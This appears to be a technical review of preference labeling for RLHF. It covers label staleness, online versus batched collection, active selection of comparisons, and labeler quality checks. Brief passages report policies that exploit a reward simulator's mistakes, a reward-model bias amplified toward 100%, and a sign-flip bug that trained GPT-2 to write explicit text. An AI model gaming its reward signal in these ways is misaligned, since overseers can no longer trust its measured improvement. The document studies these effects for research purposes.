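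Gauthier and colleagues show that this can reinforce the reward model's errors instead of correcting them. In their small experiments, reinforcement was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true preferences. They add an approximation of s to training as a penalty. In a test on a one-billion-parameter language model, this produced better responses than standard training in rounds. For a team with this problem, a more capable reward model may help more than faster labels.

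Fresh comparisons can also correct an error only after the policy has adopted it. An experiment in *Alignment Tampering* (2026) started with comparisons that favored an unwanted bias. In each further round, GPT-4.1 ranked four new responses to each of 2,560 prompts, and these rankings were added to the old data. The share of biased responses rose toward 100% in the early rounds. It rose much less in later rounds because most new comparisons were by then between two biased responses, which did not train the reward model to favor the bias. But the policy's win rate also improved less in the later rounds.

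### When staleness matters

How far the policy has moved is a better guide to whether fresh labels will help than how old the existing labels are. Ziegler and colleagues saw no benefit from fresh comparisons at a KL divergence of 6 to 10 nats, while Wolf and colleagues saw large benefits, particularly beyond 200 nats. These figures don't give a general threshold, because KL divergence adds up over the length of a response. The style continuations were 24 tokens (words or parts of words) long, while the responses in the simulated rounds could be up to 256 tokens. Wolf and colleagues also used a very small reward model with only 1,000 comparisons a round, which probably made the model easier to exploit.

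A team can find its own threshold for collecting new comparisons by checking whether the reward model still predicts people's choices between the current policy and an earlier one. If it predicts that the current policy will win 80% of the time and labelers choose it only 65% of the time, the team should collect new comparisons before training further. A few hundred judgments are enough to detect a gap of that size.

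Task difficulty matters because early responses may not contain the behavior that people would eventually prefer. If the starting model already writes both cheerful and gloomy text, labelers have the contrast they need. They lack it when a Pong player never scores, or when a model's answers to a hard question are all wrong in similar ways. On such tasks, a team can't collect the most useful comparisons in advance, because the policy hasn't yet produced the responses to compare.

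Recent production work still uses fairly long rounds. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through 15 model versions between January 2024 and September 2025, or about one every six weeks. The team tried to make each step large enough to bring progress but small enough to avoid overfitting the reward models. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased user engagement in week-long trials. The team didn't compare this schedule with a faster one, so the result shows only that rounds of this length can work.

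A team with slow labelers can avoid most staleness by changing the policy less between batches, but it will then need more rounds to reach the same total change.

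## How much frequent updating saves in labels

In simulations at Google DeepMind, a learner that updated after every 64 comparisons and chose informative pairs needed less than a tenth as many labels as offline collection. Choosing the pairs probably accounts for much of that saving. The simulations used one batch size and instant answers, so they don't show how much of the saving a team would lose with larger batches or slower labelers.

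### A simulated labeler with instant answers

Asghari and colleagues started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on example answers but not on preferences. They used 200,000 prompts on writing, coding, math, science and other subjects, with one comparison per prompt. The prompts came in 3,125 batches of 64, and the learner could update after each batch.

The labeler was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model, and trained on real human feedback. It scored both responses, used the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the scores into each response's probability of winning, and picked the winner at random according to those probabilities. To measure progress, Asghari and colleagues had the same labeler compare the trained policy's responses to 1,000 new prompts with the starting model's. The win rate is the average probability that the trained policy's response wins.

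This setup favors the learner in some ways. Unlike people, the simulator follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. It also provides both the training labels and the final scores, so a policy that exploited the simulator's mistakes would still appear to improve.

### Four ways to use the labels

In offline training, the starting policy generates two responses to every prompt. Once all the labels are in, the learner fits a reward model and trains the policy against it, saving a copy of the policy every 160 updates. The learner keeps the copy with the highest win rate on a separate set of prompts.

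In periodic training, the learner follows the same steps with only the first 400 batches, or 25,600 labels. The resulting policy generates the next 25,600 pairs. The learner then restarts from the initial reward model and policy and trains both on all 51,200 labels. With 200,000 labels, this takes about eight rounds.

The online method never restarts training from scratch. For each of the 64 prompts in a batch, the current policy generates 16 responses, and the learner sends two of them, chosen at random, to the labeler. When the labels arrive, the learner adjusts the reward model slightly, then the policy, and moves on to the next batch.

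Information-directed exploration differs from the online method mainly in how the learner chooses which two of the 16 responses to send. It sends the pair whose label it predicts will be most informative, rather than a random pair.

Starting over each round requires more total training as rounds get shorter. After seven periods of 400 batches, the periodic learner has done four times as much training as one that went through the labels once. If it started over after every batch of 64, it would do about 1,560 times as much by the end of the run.

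Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from the labels, without a reward model. This did somewhat better than offline training but much worse than their online method.

### Keeping online training from collapsing

Earlier online methods tended to improve for a while and then get sharply worse. A developer can keep a copy from before the collapse or lower the learning rate, but both left Asghari and colleagues with a weaker policy. They instead made a small change to the training signal, which they call an affirmative nudge. When the policy trains on response Y, paired with response Y′, the signal is

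P(Y preferred to Y′) − 1/2 + ε

where the reward model supplies the probability and ε is a small positive constant. A positive signal makes Y more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

The learner uses each pair in both orders. Suppose the reward model gives Y an 80% chance of beating Y′. Without the nudge, ε, Y gets a signal of +0.3 and Y′ gets −0.3. With an ε of 0.05, they get +0.35 and −0.25, so training raises probabilities a little more than it lowers them.

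Asghari and colleagues show that this prevents the collapse but don't explain in detail why. A plausible reason is that when training makes a response less likely, the lost probability goes to other responses, including bad ones that nobody has compared. Raising the probability of responses the policy already writes is safer.

### Choosing pairs by disagreement

To estimate uncertainty, the learner adds an ensemble of 100 small networks to the reward model, increasing its size by less than 5%. Each member combines the main reward estimate with a fixed random network and one trained on the labels. Training brings the members' predictions together where there are many relevant labels, while the random networks keep them apart elsewhere.

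Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs. For each pair, every member predicts the probability that the first response wins, and the learner picks the pair with the highest variance among the 100 predictions.

This differs from looking for pairs with a predicted preference near 50%. If all 100 members predict an even 50% split, the outcome is uncertain but the variance is zero, and one more label would change little. If half predict 10% and half predict 90%, the average is still 50%, but a label would show which half is closer to the truth.

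In one example, the prompt asks whether a passage about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral."

Asghari and colleagues produced this example with the initial ensemble, before it had trained on any labels. So even a team that sends out all its comparisons in one batch could use an ensemble to avoid pairs with nearly the same meaning. Only the further improvement from updating the ensemble depends on getting labels back early, and the experiment doesn't measure it separately.

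### A tenfold saving and a projected thousandfold one

With information-directed exploration, fewer than 20,000 labels produced the same win rate as offline training on 200,000. Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels would match a billion offline ones. To get this figure, they fitted a curve to the results of each method:

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels, and a and b are constants that they fitted separately for each method.

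As the number of online labels grows 50-fold, from 20,000 to a million, the number of offline labels needed to match them grows 5,000-fold, from 200,000 to a billion. Each doubling of the online labels therefore multiplies the matching number of offline labels by about 4.5. If the true factor were 3.5, the gain at a million online labels would be about 235-fold instead of 1,000-fold. A small error in the fit makes a large difference because the offline curve extends to 5,000 times as many labels as there were training prompts.

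### What each change contributed

Periodic training, plain online training and information-directed exploration all did much better than offline training, and information-directed exploration did best. According to a newsletter review, The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, the other two help but do not match it. Asghari and colleagues report a tenfold saving only for the full method, so it would be wrong to credit all of it to small batches.

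The tenfold figure also can't be used to judge periodic training. The periodic learner first refreshes its policy at 25,600 labels, so at 20,000 it is still identical to the offline learner. With a period of 5,000 labels, it would have refreshed its policy three times before reaching 20,000.

Comparing periodic with online training doesn't isolate update frequency either, because several other things change too.

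| | Periodic | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Labels between updates to the policy that writes the responses | 25,600 | 64 |
| Starting point for each update | The initial models | The latest models |
| Response pairs used to train the policy, per label | 2 | 8 |
| How the learner picks those pairs | At random | Mostly the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses |
| Affirmative nudge | No | Yes |

The third row counts the two orders of each pair separately. The online learner can train on more pairs than it has labels for because the reward model scores them. A periodic learner could do the same, and some of the online method's advantage may come from this extra training.

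The comparison between the online method and information-directed exploration is much cleaner, because both update after every 64 labels and differ mainly in how they choose pairs. Information-directed exploration also has a larger final layer in its reward model, but a larger layer didn't help the other methods.

Asghari and colleagues write that periodic training improves as the period gets shorter, which is plausible, but they report results for only one period.

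### Selection with a fixed language model

An earlier experiment, in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to isolating the effect of selection. It kept a small language model, Gemini Nano, fixed and trained only a reward model on top of it. In each round, Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses to each of 32 prompts. The learner picked one pair of responses per prompt, got a simulated labeler's preference for each pair, and updated the reward model. In the final test, the reward model picked the best of 100 responses to each new prompt.

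They compared four ways of picking pairs:

- Passive exploration picks two responses at random.
- Boltzmann exploration strongly favors responses with high predicted rewards.
- Infomax picks the pair on which an ensemble of 10 members disagrees most.
- Double Thompson sampling picks an ensemble member at random and takes the response it scores highest. It then draws further members until one ranks a different response first.

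Double Thompson sampling did best. With about 3,000 labels, it matched what passive exploration achieved with 30,000. Infomax did very well early but later fell far behind, possibly because it kept collecting labels on responses that earlier labels had shown to be poor.

The 2026 experiment's information-directed exploration uses essentially the infomax rule. The policy improves during training, so fewer of its 16 candidates should be poor, and the rule may waste fewer labels. But Asghari and colleagues don't report a comparison with double Thompson sampling.

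Passive exploration used a fixed language model and random pairs, so frequent updates couldn't improve the comparisons it collected. The tenfold saving must therefore have come from using the reward model to choose pairs.

Estimating uncertainty accounted for only part of that saving. The final test depended on ranking the best of 100 responses, and a learner that compares high-scoring responses gets more training on such rankings. Boltzmann exploration also compares high-scoring responses, but without an ensemble to estimate uncertainty. Double Thompson sampling still did much better, so the uncertainty estimates evidently helped.

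Two details make the tenfold figure less certain. The learners trained on only their latest 3,200 comparisons at any time, which may have held back the passive learner in particular. All the curves also appeared to level off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attributed to the reward model's limited capacity. The curves used for the thousandfold projection don't level off before a 100% win rate.

The simulated labeler was realistically noisy. When shown the same pair twice, it picked the same response about 62% of the time, compared with 68% for the people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*.

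### When selection fails despite instant answers

A learner can collect the wrong comparisons even if it receives every label immediately. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) studies methods that favor responses whose rewards are uncertain but might be high.

In one of their examples, one of three possible responses has a reward of 1 and the other two have a reward of 0. The learner doesn't know how the two poor responses compare with the good one, so it trains its policy to write the poor ones more often. Because both responses in each comparison come from that policy, the learner keeps comparing the two poor responses with each other, which gives it no information about the good one.

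Li and Yan proved that, with a probability of at least 16%, the policy stays well below the best possible one for exp(r_max/β)/2 comparisons, where r_max is the largest possible reward and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. That is about 11,000 comparisons if r_max is 10 times β, and more than 240 million if it is 20 times β. To avoid this, they take one response from the latest policy and the other from the policy before it.

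Another popular approach adds a bonus to the reward model's training to encourage exploration. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, proved that under the usual KL penalty, training leads to the same policies with or without a common version of this bonus.

### Fresh responses without selection

Fresh responses can also save many labels when the learner doesn't choose which pairs to label. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyzed DPO run in rounds. In each round, the current policy generates a batch of random pairs, labelers judge them, and the learner fits a new policy to that batch.

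The number of labels needed depends on a coverage number, C, which is high when the policy rarely produces the kinds of responses that distinguish the ideal policy from others. In the worst case, C grows as e^(2r), where r is the distance between the policy's parameters and the ideal ones. This is about 22,000 when r is 5 and about 150 when r is 2.5. A rough first update can therefore make the next batch far more informative.

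To reduce the error to ε, an offline learner needs on the order of C/ε² labels. A learner that updates after each batch needs about log(R/ε) batches, where R is the largest distance it might start from. Each batch must contain about C or R²/ε² labels, whichever is larger. Suppose C is 10,000, R is 5 and ε is 0.1. Ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors, the offline learner needs a million labels, while the batch learner needs about 40,000, in four batches of 10,000.

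This result supports using a few large batches rather than hundreds of small ones. The guarantee does not hold for batches much smaller than C. This minimum batch size exists partly because the method fits each new policy to the latest batch alone. The online method in the DeepMind experiment builds on everything it learned from earlier batches, so it may work with smaller batches.

Under a slightly stronger assumption, the learner can start with a large batch, shrink the next few batches as its policy improves, and finish with another large batch for precision. This schedule differs from the steadily growing batches that minimize regret in ordinary bandit problems.

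Kim and colleagues also designed a method that needs only two rounds. Half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed set of prompts and responses, chosen before training to cover the relevant features evenly. The method assumes that these features are known and don't change, as does the rest of their analysis of DPO. In their experiments with language models, DPO with fresh responses did better than offline DPO and improved steadily from round to round.

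### Updating incrementally or starting over

Incremental updating helps mainly by making frequent updates computationally practical. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025) replaces the usual refit of the reward model with incremental updates and proves that this can improve both label and computational efficiency. The proof again assumes fixed features.

Wolf and colleagues found that continuing to train the same policy is riskier. Asghari and colleagues did so for a whole run, but their results without the nudge suggest that this works only with some protection against collapse. Neither experiment shows whether incremental updating saves labels when the batch size stays the same.

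### An experiment that would separate the effects

The most direct way to test batch size would be to collect the same number of labels over different numbers of rounds. Recent experiments with more rounds, including work by Wolf and colleagues, have often also used more labels.

*Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a similar limitation. It tested batches of 5, 10 and 20 pieces of feedback to adapt a language model to users' preferences. Performance improved on 4 of 13 tasks with the smallest batches, 7 with the middle size and 11 with the largest. But the number of rounds was the same for every batch size, so the learner processed four times as much feedback with batches of 20 as with batches of 5. The learner also revised written guidance instead of the model's parameters. Still, the results are a reminder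 that an update based on only a few examples can depend too much on which examples they are.

Lanchantin and colleagues did vary how often they refreshed the responses, but they weren't testing how to spend a limited label budget.

The DeepMind setup would suit a better test because simulated labels require only computing time. Each row below changes one thing and keeps the total number of labels and training steps fixed.

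| Effect to measure | What to vary | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | Batches of 64, 640, 6,400 or 25,600 | Online method, instant answers |
| Latency | Answers that arrive 0, 20, 100 or 300 batches late | Online method, batches of 64 |
| Incremental updating | Continuing from the latest models or starting over | Batches of 25,600, same nudge and training pairs |
| Freshness | Age of the policy that writes the responses | Random choice of pairs |
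| Updated selection | Age of the ensemble that picks the pairs | Age of the policy |

When a batch of 25,600 answers arrives, the learner should still process them 64 at a time, so that the test changes the label batch without also changing the gradient minibatch. The test would also need several runs per setting, because differences between runs could easily hide a modest effect.

The results would matter a great deal for human labeling, but updating this often could make a project take longer. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes 313 rounds, or about 45 weeks at one round a day. A team that collected 200,000 labels offline at 10,000 a week would finish labeling in 20 weeks.

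The team could instead keep sending out comparisons while it waited. At 10,000 a week and a latency of one day, about 1,400 comparisons would be unanswered at any time, so the learner would be about 22 batches behind, which might do little harm. With a latency of two weeks, the team would send out all 20,000 comparisons before the first answer came back, so the online method would collect its labels exactly as an offline one does.

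## Choosing the comparisons that go into one batch

If a learning algorithm fills a batch with the comparisons it is least certain about, many of them may be nearly the same, because it selects them all before any answer can show that the rest are unnecessary. It can avoid this by evaluating the batch as a whole instead of scoring each comparison separately. However, tests on language models have given conflicting results on whether active selection, which means choosing comparisons for their expected value to learning, works better than random selection.

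### Why the most uncertain comparisons can make a poor batch

Suppose a reward model can't predict whether people prefer bulleted lists or plain paragraphs. It will then be uncertain about every pair that compares the two, whatever the prompt. If the learner ranks all candidate pairs by uncertainty and sends out the top B, where B is the batch size, thousands of pairs about formatting could come ahead of everything else. A few hundred answers would be enough to learn the preference. A learner that collects 64 labels at a time could then switch to other comparisons, but one that sends out 10,000 pairs at once has already requested labels for the remaining formatting pairs.

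Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019) measured this effect in *BatchBALD*, using labels for images of handwritten digits. Taking the top-scoring images worked much worse in batches of 40 than one at a time. When they tripled the dataset by adding slightly altered copies of every image, this method did worse than random selection with batches of only 10. On a harder dataset of letters and digits, it did not beat random selection with batches of 5, even without added copies.

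Taking the top B is still a standard method for language models. *CoAct* (2026) compares against a version that labels the prompts on which the model's responses are most uncertain.

### Measuring redundancy in bits

One bit is the information in a reliable answer to a question with even odds. More generally, an answer with probability p has an entropy, or average uncertainty, of

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

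bits. This is 1 at 50%, 0.88 at 70% and 0.81 at 75%. Labelers make mistakes, so some of the uncertainty about their answer is noise and would remain even if the learner knew what people really prefer. The expected information from a comparison is the entropy of the answer minus this noise. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, use this quantity to choose comparisons one at a time, and they point out that no answer can provide more than one bit.

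Human answers usually provide much less than one bit. If labelers' answers match what people really prefer 75% of the time, a question whose two answers seemed equally likely beforehand yields 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits.

Joint information applies the same subtraction to all the answers in a batch together:

joint information = H(all B answers) − average H(all B answers, given people's true preferences)

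Suppose the learner asks two labelers the same even-odds question, and they make mistakes independently. They agree 62.5% of the time. Their two answers together have an entropy of 1.95 bits, of which 1.62 bits is noise, so the batch yields 0.33 bits of information. The learner could instead ask that question once and add an unrelated one with 70–30 odds. Information from unrelated questions adds up, so this batch yields 0.19 + 0.16 = 0.35 bits.

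| Batch | Labelers right 75% of the time | Perfect labelers |
|---|---|---|
| One even-odds question, asked twice | 0.33 bits | 1.00 bits |
| One even-odds question and one 70–30 question | 0.35 bits | 1.88 bits |
| One even-odds question, asked ten times | 0.84 bits | 1.00 bits |
| Ten unrelated 70–30 questions | 1.60 bits | 8.81 bits |

Repeating a question is useful only when labelers are noisy. Their first answer moves the odds only from 50–50 to 75–25, so asking again provides as much information as a new question with 75–25 odds. In the two-question batches, noise therefore reduces the information lost to redundancy from 47% to about 5%.

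The penalty grows further in larger batches. Ten copies of one question yield about half as much information as ten unrelated questions, even with noisy labelers. A learner that picks the ten highest-scoring questions would still choose the copies, because each copy scores 0.19 bits on its own, while each unrelated question scores 0.16.

### Building a batch one comparison at a time

There are about 22 quadrillion ways to choose 10 comparisons from 200 candidates, so the learner can't check every possible batch. BatchBALD, the method that Kirsch and colleagues proposed, uses a greedy procedure instead:

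1. Pick the comparison with the most information by itself.
2. For each remaining candidate, calculate the joint information of the batch with that candidate added, and keep the candidate that gives the highest total.
3. Repeat the second step until the batch is full.

The learner needs no labels between steps because the calculation averages over the possible answers. In the example with noisy labelers, a copy of the first question would add 0.14 bits and the 70–30 question would add 0.16, so the learner picks the 70–30 question.

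Joint information has diminishing returns, meaning a comparison never adds more to a batch than it would have added when the batch was smaller. This guarantees that the greedy batch contains at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the information in the best possible batch. On the handwritten digits, with batches of 10, the median greedy run reached 95% accuracy after 200 labels, compared with 250 for taking the top ten. Greedy selection did almost as well as choosing one image at a time.

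The joint information becomes difficult to calculate for batches of thousands of comparisons. Ten comparisons with two possible answers each have 1,024 combinations of answers, and 40 comparisons have about a trillion, so the learner has to estimate the joint information from a sample.

The learner's measure of its own uncertainty also limits how many comparisons it can usefully choose for one batch. If it uses an ensemble of 100 reward models, it can expect to learn at most log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits, enough to identify which of the 100 is right. At 0.19 bits each, 35 comparisons with no overlap would reach that limit, and the calculation could no longer distinguish useful candidates from useless ones. To choose 10,000 comparisons, a team would need a far larger ensemble or a simpler rule.

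### Spreading the batch out

One simpler rule is to require that the comparisons in a batch differ from one another. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) developed methods of this kind for teaching robots from people's preferences. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) added another method and compared them all.

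They describe each comparison by the difference between two clips in features such as speed and distance from other cars. The learner draws 500,000 candidate comparisons at random and keeps the 200 that are individually most informative. It then chooses ten of those in one of four ways:

- Medoid selection sorts the 200 into ten clusters and takes the most central comparison from each.
- Boundary medoid selection does the same using only comparisons on the outer edge of the set, which tend to be further apart.
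- Successive elimination finds the two most similar comparisons, drops the less informative one and repeats until ten remain.
- A determinantal point process gives each possible batch a score that rises with informativeness and falls with similarity.

In a simple version of the last method, the score for a pair of comparisons is q₁²q₂²(1 − s²), where q₁ and q₂ measure how informative each comparison is and s measures how similar they are. Two identical comparisons have a similarity of 1, so they score zero. Two comparisons with a similarity of 0.5 score 75% of what they would if they had nothing in common. The learner builds the batch greedily, adding whichever comparison raises the score most.

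In simulations, the determinantal method did best on four of five tasks and successive elimination did best on the fifth. Taking the ten most informative comparisons ranked last overall. The differences would probably be smaller with real labelers, because the simulated users never made mistakes, and redundant comparisons are least useful when every answer is correct. Biyik and colleagues also had ten people answer 150 comparisons per task, in batches of ten chosen by successive elimination. About 70 answers were enough for sensible driving, but they didn't try the other methods on these people.

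When a team chooses varied comparisons for a language model, it matters which differences the team uses to vary them. A comparison about cooking and one about tax law may both pair a bulleted list with a paragraph. Sorting prompts by topic would miss this overlap. Sorting by the difference between the two responses could catch it, provided the features used to measure that difference include formatting.

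### Optimal experimental design

If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the learner can calculate how much a batch would reveal about the weights. Statisticians call this approach optimal experimental design. Let x be the difference in features between the two responses in a comparison. The learner keeps a matrix

V = λI + sum of x xᵀ over the comparisons chosen so far

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive constant. A common measure of the batch's information is the determinant of V, which a new comparison multiplies by 1 + xᵀV⁻¹x. The learner therefore picks the candidate with the highest xᵀV⁻¹x, updates V and repeats.

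Suppose there are two features, length and politeness, and V starts as the identity matrix. Some candidate pairs differ by 1 in length only, and others differ by 0.9 in politeness only. The length pairs score 1 and the politeness pairs score 0.81, so the learner picks a length pair first. The remaining length pairs then score only 0.5, so the learner picks a politeness pair next.

The learner can update V after every pick because the update doesn't depend on the answers. The calculation is also fast enough for large batches, but it again assumes that the features are known and fixed. This version also ignores how predictable each answer is.

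In Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' method, lazy updates let the learner gather unlabeled pairs before requesting labels, and the learner then uses this procedure to choose which pairs to send out. It stops adding comparisons once the chosen ones would provide as much information as labeling every gathered pair once. In their pole-balancing test, the version with this step reached the highest reward of the three versions and used significantly fewer labels. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proposes a different design objective, with a problem-specific guarantee on the number of labels.

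*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar score to language models. The batched version in its experiments scores every candidate once, takes the top B, and updates V only after the batch. In the example above, it would fill the batch with length pairs until they ran out. Updating V after each pick would avoid this, and would take some extra computing time but no extra labels.

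### What a well-chosen batch still lacks

A batch chosen to avoid redundancy can still be worse than questions chosen one at a time. Kirsch and colleagues show that, under ideal conditions, each greedy pick in a batch is at most as good as one made after seeing the answers to the earlier picks.

Suppose people like longer responses up to some limit between 0 and 1,100 words, and each comparison reveals without error whether the limit is above or below a chosen length. Ten comparisons at evenly spaced lengths in one batch narrow the limit to a range of 100 words. Two batches of five narrow it to a range of about 31 words, because the learner can place the whole second batch within the range that the first identified. Ten comparisons made one at a time, each at the middle of the remaining range, narrow it to about one word.

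### Tests of active against random selection

The early results on language models favored active selection. Das and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, using preferences from a sentiment classifier. A reward model trained on an actively chosen 5% of a pool of 5,000 comparisons was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. The policy trained with an actively chosen 10% of the pool beat the one trained with a random 40% about 60% of the time.

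They saw the same 60% win rate on a dialogue task with a two-billion-parameter model and equal numbers of labels. But they had deliberately given the pool for this task a larger share of nearly tied pairs, which they expected to hurt random selection. Their score favors pairs with large differences in features, so part of the gain may have come from avoiding near-ties.

Das and colleagues also proved that random selection of prompts can fail badly. In their example, all prompts but one test the same feature. A learner that draws 1,000 prompts at random from a million has at least a 99.8% chance of missing the exception and then choosing the wrong response to it. This counts as a failure because they judge a policy by its worst prompt. A mistake on one prompt in a million would hardly affect the policy's average quality.

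More recent results are less favorable to active selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active and random selection in online DPO, using AI judges and policies with up to 7 billion parameters. With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, active selection gave no significant advantage under a strong reward model and did worse than random selection when GPT-5-mini was the judge. On a harmlessness task judged by GPT-5-mini, random selection had the higher win rate for every policy, although active selection preserved more of the models' general abilities.

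Active selection helped most where training was unstable. When a two-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained on the harmlessness task with a safety-focused judge, random selection lowered its scores on standard benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points, while active selection left them almost unchanged. The average drop came mostly from occasional runs that collapsed. Active selection avoided those collapses but didn't produce meaningfully higher win rates.

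Each cycle of selecting, labeling and updating took about 20 times as long with active selection. That is a serious drawback when an AI judge answers immediately, but probably a smaller one when people take days to answer and every label costs money.

Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule, so these results don't rule out other kinds of active selection. The rule first keeps the prompts on which the policy is most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest difference in predicted reward. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these pairs have the most predictable outcomes, so labeling one is useful mainly when the model is confidently wrong. The rule also scores candidates separately and doesn't prevent overlap within a batch. In the 2026 DeepMind simulations, where active selection did beat random pairs, the learner chose pairs by ensemble disagreement and took only one per prompt, which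 guarantees some variety.

### Batches of 5, 10, 20 and 40

In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) appear to test batch size directly. They trained simulated robot arms with preferences from a vision-language model, an AI model that takes both images and text. For each pair of images, the model picked the one closer to the goal, such as an open drawer. They tried 5, 10, 20 and 40 labels per batch on four tasks. Batches of 5 consistently performed worst, and the other three sizes performed about equally well.

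The total number of labels changed too. The system requested a batch every 4,000 steps of a million-step run and never reached its cap of 20,000 labels, so the four settings used roughly 1,250, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 labels. The number of batches stayed at about 250, so the experiment shows that the smallest total was too small but provides little evidence about batch size.

The result also provides little evidence about human labels or active selection, because a vision-language model supplied the labels and the system drew its image pairs at random. In a separate check, the model was right 59% of the time on the easiest of the four tasks and no better than chance on two others. At 59% accuracy, even the best question yields less than 0.03 bits of information. Müller and Kudenko designed their training method so that wrong labels can slow learning but not change which behavior is best.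 This may explain why more labels made so little difference.

### The case for random batches

Random selection is simple because it needs no ensemble, features or extra responses. A learner that picks the best pair out of 16 responses has to generate eight times as many as one that generates only two. Random selection also doesn't rely on the reward model's uncertainty estimates. If the model's predictions for some kind of response are wrong but have low uncertainty, selecting by uncertainty won't pick out those responses, but a random batch will include them about as often as they occur.

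Oh and colleagues suggest that random pairs do well because the current policy's responses are already varied and relevant, so random selection provides diversity with almost no extra work. This fits the calculation in bits, where the best batch contains little more information than a typical one if most candidates are unrelated and nearly all have reasonably even odds. Active selection helps more when the pool contains many near-duplicates or many pairs with obvious winners.

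A random batch also shows how the model performs on typical prompts, if the team draws it from prompts that users send. Kirsch and colleagues warn that their method doesn't select examples in proportion to how often they occur in the dataset. Measuring a reward model on comparisons chosen because they are hard to predict will underestimate its accuracy and make any check for staleness misleading. A team that uses active selection can avoid these errors by setting aside a few hundred random comparisons in each batch.

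Random data may also be more useful for training later models. An actively chosen batch targets the gaps in one reward model, and its successor may have different gaps. None of the experiments above tested how well an actively chosen dataset works for a later model, but a team that expects to reuse its comparisons for years has good reason to be cautious about active selection.

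## How label quality changes within and between batches

A team that collects labels in batches can check the answers and discard bad ones before training on any of them, which is much harder when each answer trains the reward model as soon as it arrives. But people who label in the same week can share an error that the usual checks miss. Labels also tend to get noisier from batch to batch, even when the labelers remain just as careful.

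### What a team can check before training

Quality control starts with calibration before a batch goes out. Labelers judge the same practice items and discuss their disagreements. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students did two practice rounds on 65 tweets before labeling about 3,500 more.

During labeling, the team can mix in hidden test items whose correct answers it already knows. It can also have several people judge the same comparison to measure how much they disagree, though some disagreement reflects real differences in taste. Giving one person the same comparison twice shows whether that person's preference is stable.

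In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check labelers' consistency before combining their answers. When they excluded the least consistent labelers from existing data, the majority's verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This doesn't show that the new verdicts are better, so a team needs time to look at whom it is excluding. Checking consistency with repeated questions also misses some problems, since a labeler who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look perfectly consistent.

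Repeated labels seem more useful for testing a reward model than for training one. Nie and colleagues had three people judge each pair in a sample of responses from their chat characters. A reward model trained on one randomly chosen label per pair predicted unanimous judgments 71% of the time, and a model trained only on unanimous pairs did no better. Training appeared to raise the first model's accuracy only from 59% to 60% when the team tested it against single labels, but from 67% to 71% when they tested it against unanimous ones. They caution that tasks with factual answers may need stricter agreement in training too.

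A pause also gives a team time to revise its instructions. When the chat characters began to overuse emojis in versions 11 and 12, Nie and colleagues changed their labeling guidelines and training data, and emoji use fell again over the next three versions. But labels collected under old instructions may contradict the new ones, so they otherwise changed their guidelines as little as possible.

### Why quality control failed in a low-latency system

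Ziegler and colleagues used several of these checks in 2019, when they trained GPT-2 on labels that arrived during training. The labeling company Scale AI first taught the task to a few trusted labelers. Comparisons on which several of them agreed became hidden tests for freelancers, and the company removed those who did badly. Five percent of all comparisons received answers from five different people.

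Scale AI had to do a lot of work to make these checks fast enough for online training, and label quality still declined over long periods. The system might train the reward model on some of a poor labeler's answers before identifying that person. The researchers often noticed a drop in quality only after a training run had ended.

The test items also became easier to recognize. They all came from the starting policy, so they no longer looked like the other comparisons once training had changed the policy. A labeler who noticed this could have been careful only on the test items. With batches, trusted labelers can prepare new test items from the latest policy's responses before everyone else starts.

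In one run, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy learned to write only sexually explicit text, which the instructions told labelers to rate very low. The researchers were asleep and didn't notice until training had finished. They suggested giving every labeler a way to stop a run. A team that works in batches can also read a sample of responses before paying anyone to label them.

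Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting labels in batches, partly because a longer wait makes quality control simpler. But they collected their offline labels through the fast system too, so their comparison of online and offline training doesn't show how much the speed reduced label quality.

### How long it takes to catch a guesser

Suppose a labeler guesses on 100 two-way comparisons a day, 5 of which are test items. The team wants to remove guessers but keep labelers who get 75% of test items right. The table shows how often the team would misjudge each kind of labeler.

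| Days | Test items | Correct answers needed to pass | Guessers who pass | 75%-accurate labelers who fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 19% | 37% |
| 4 | 20 | 13 | 13% | 10% |
| 15 | 75 | 48 | 1% | 1% |

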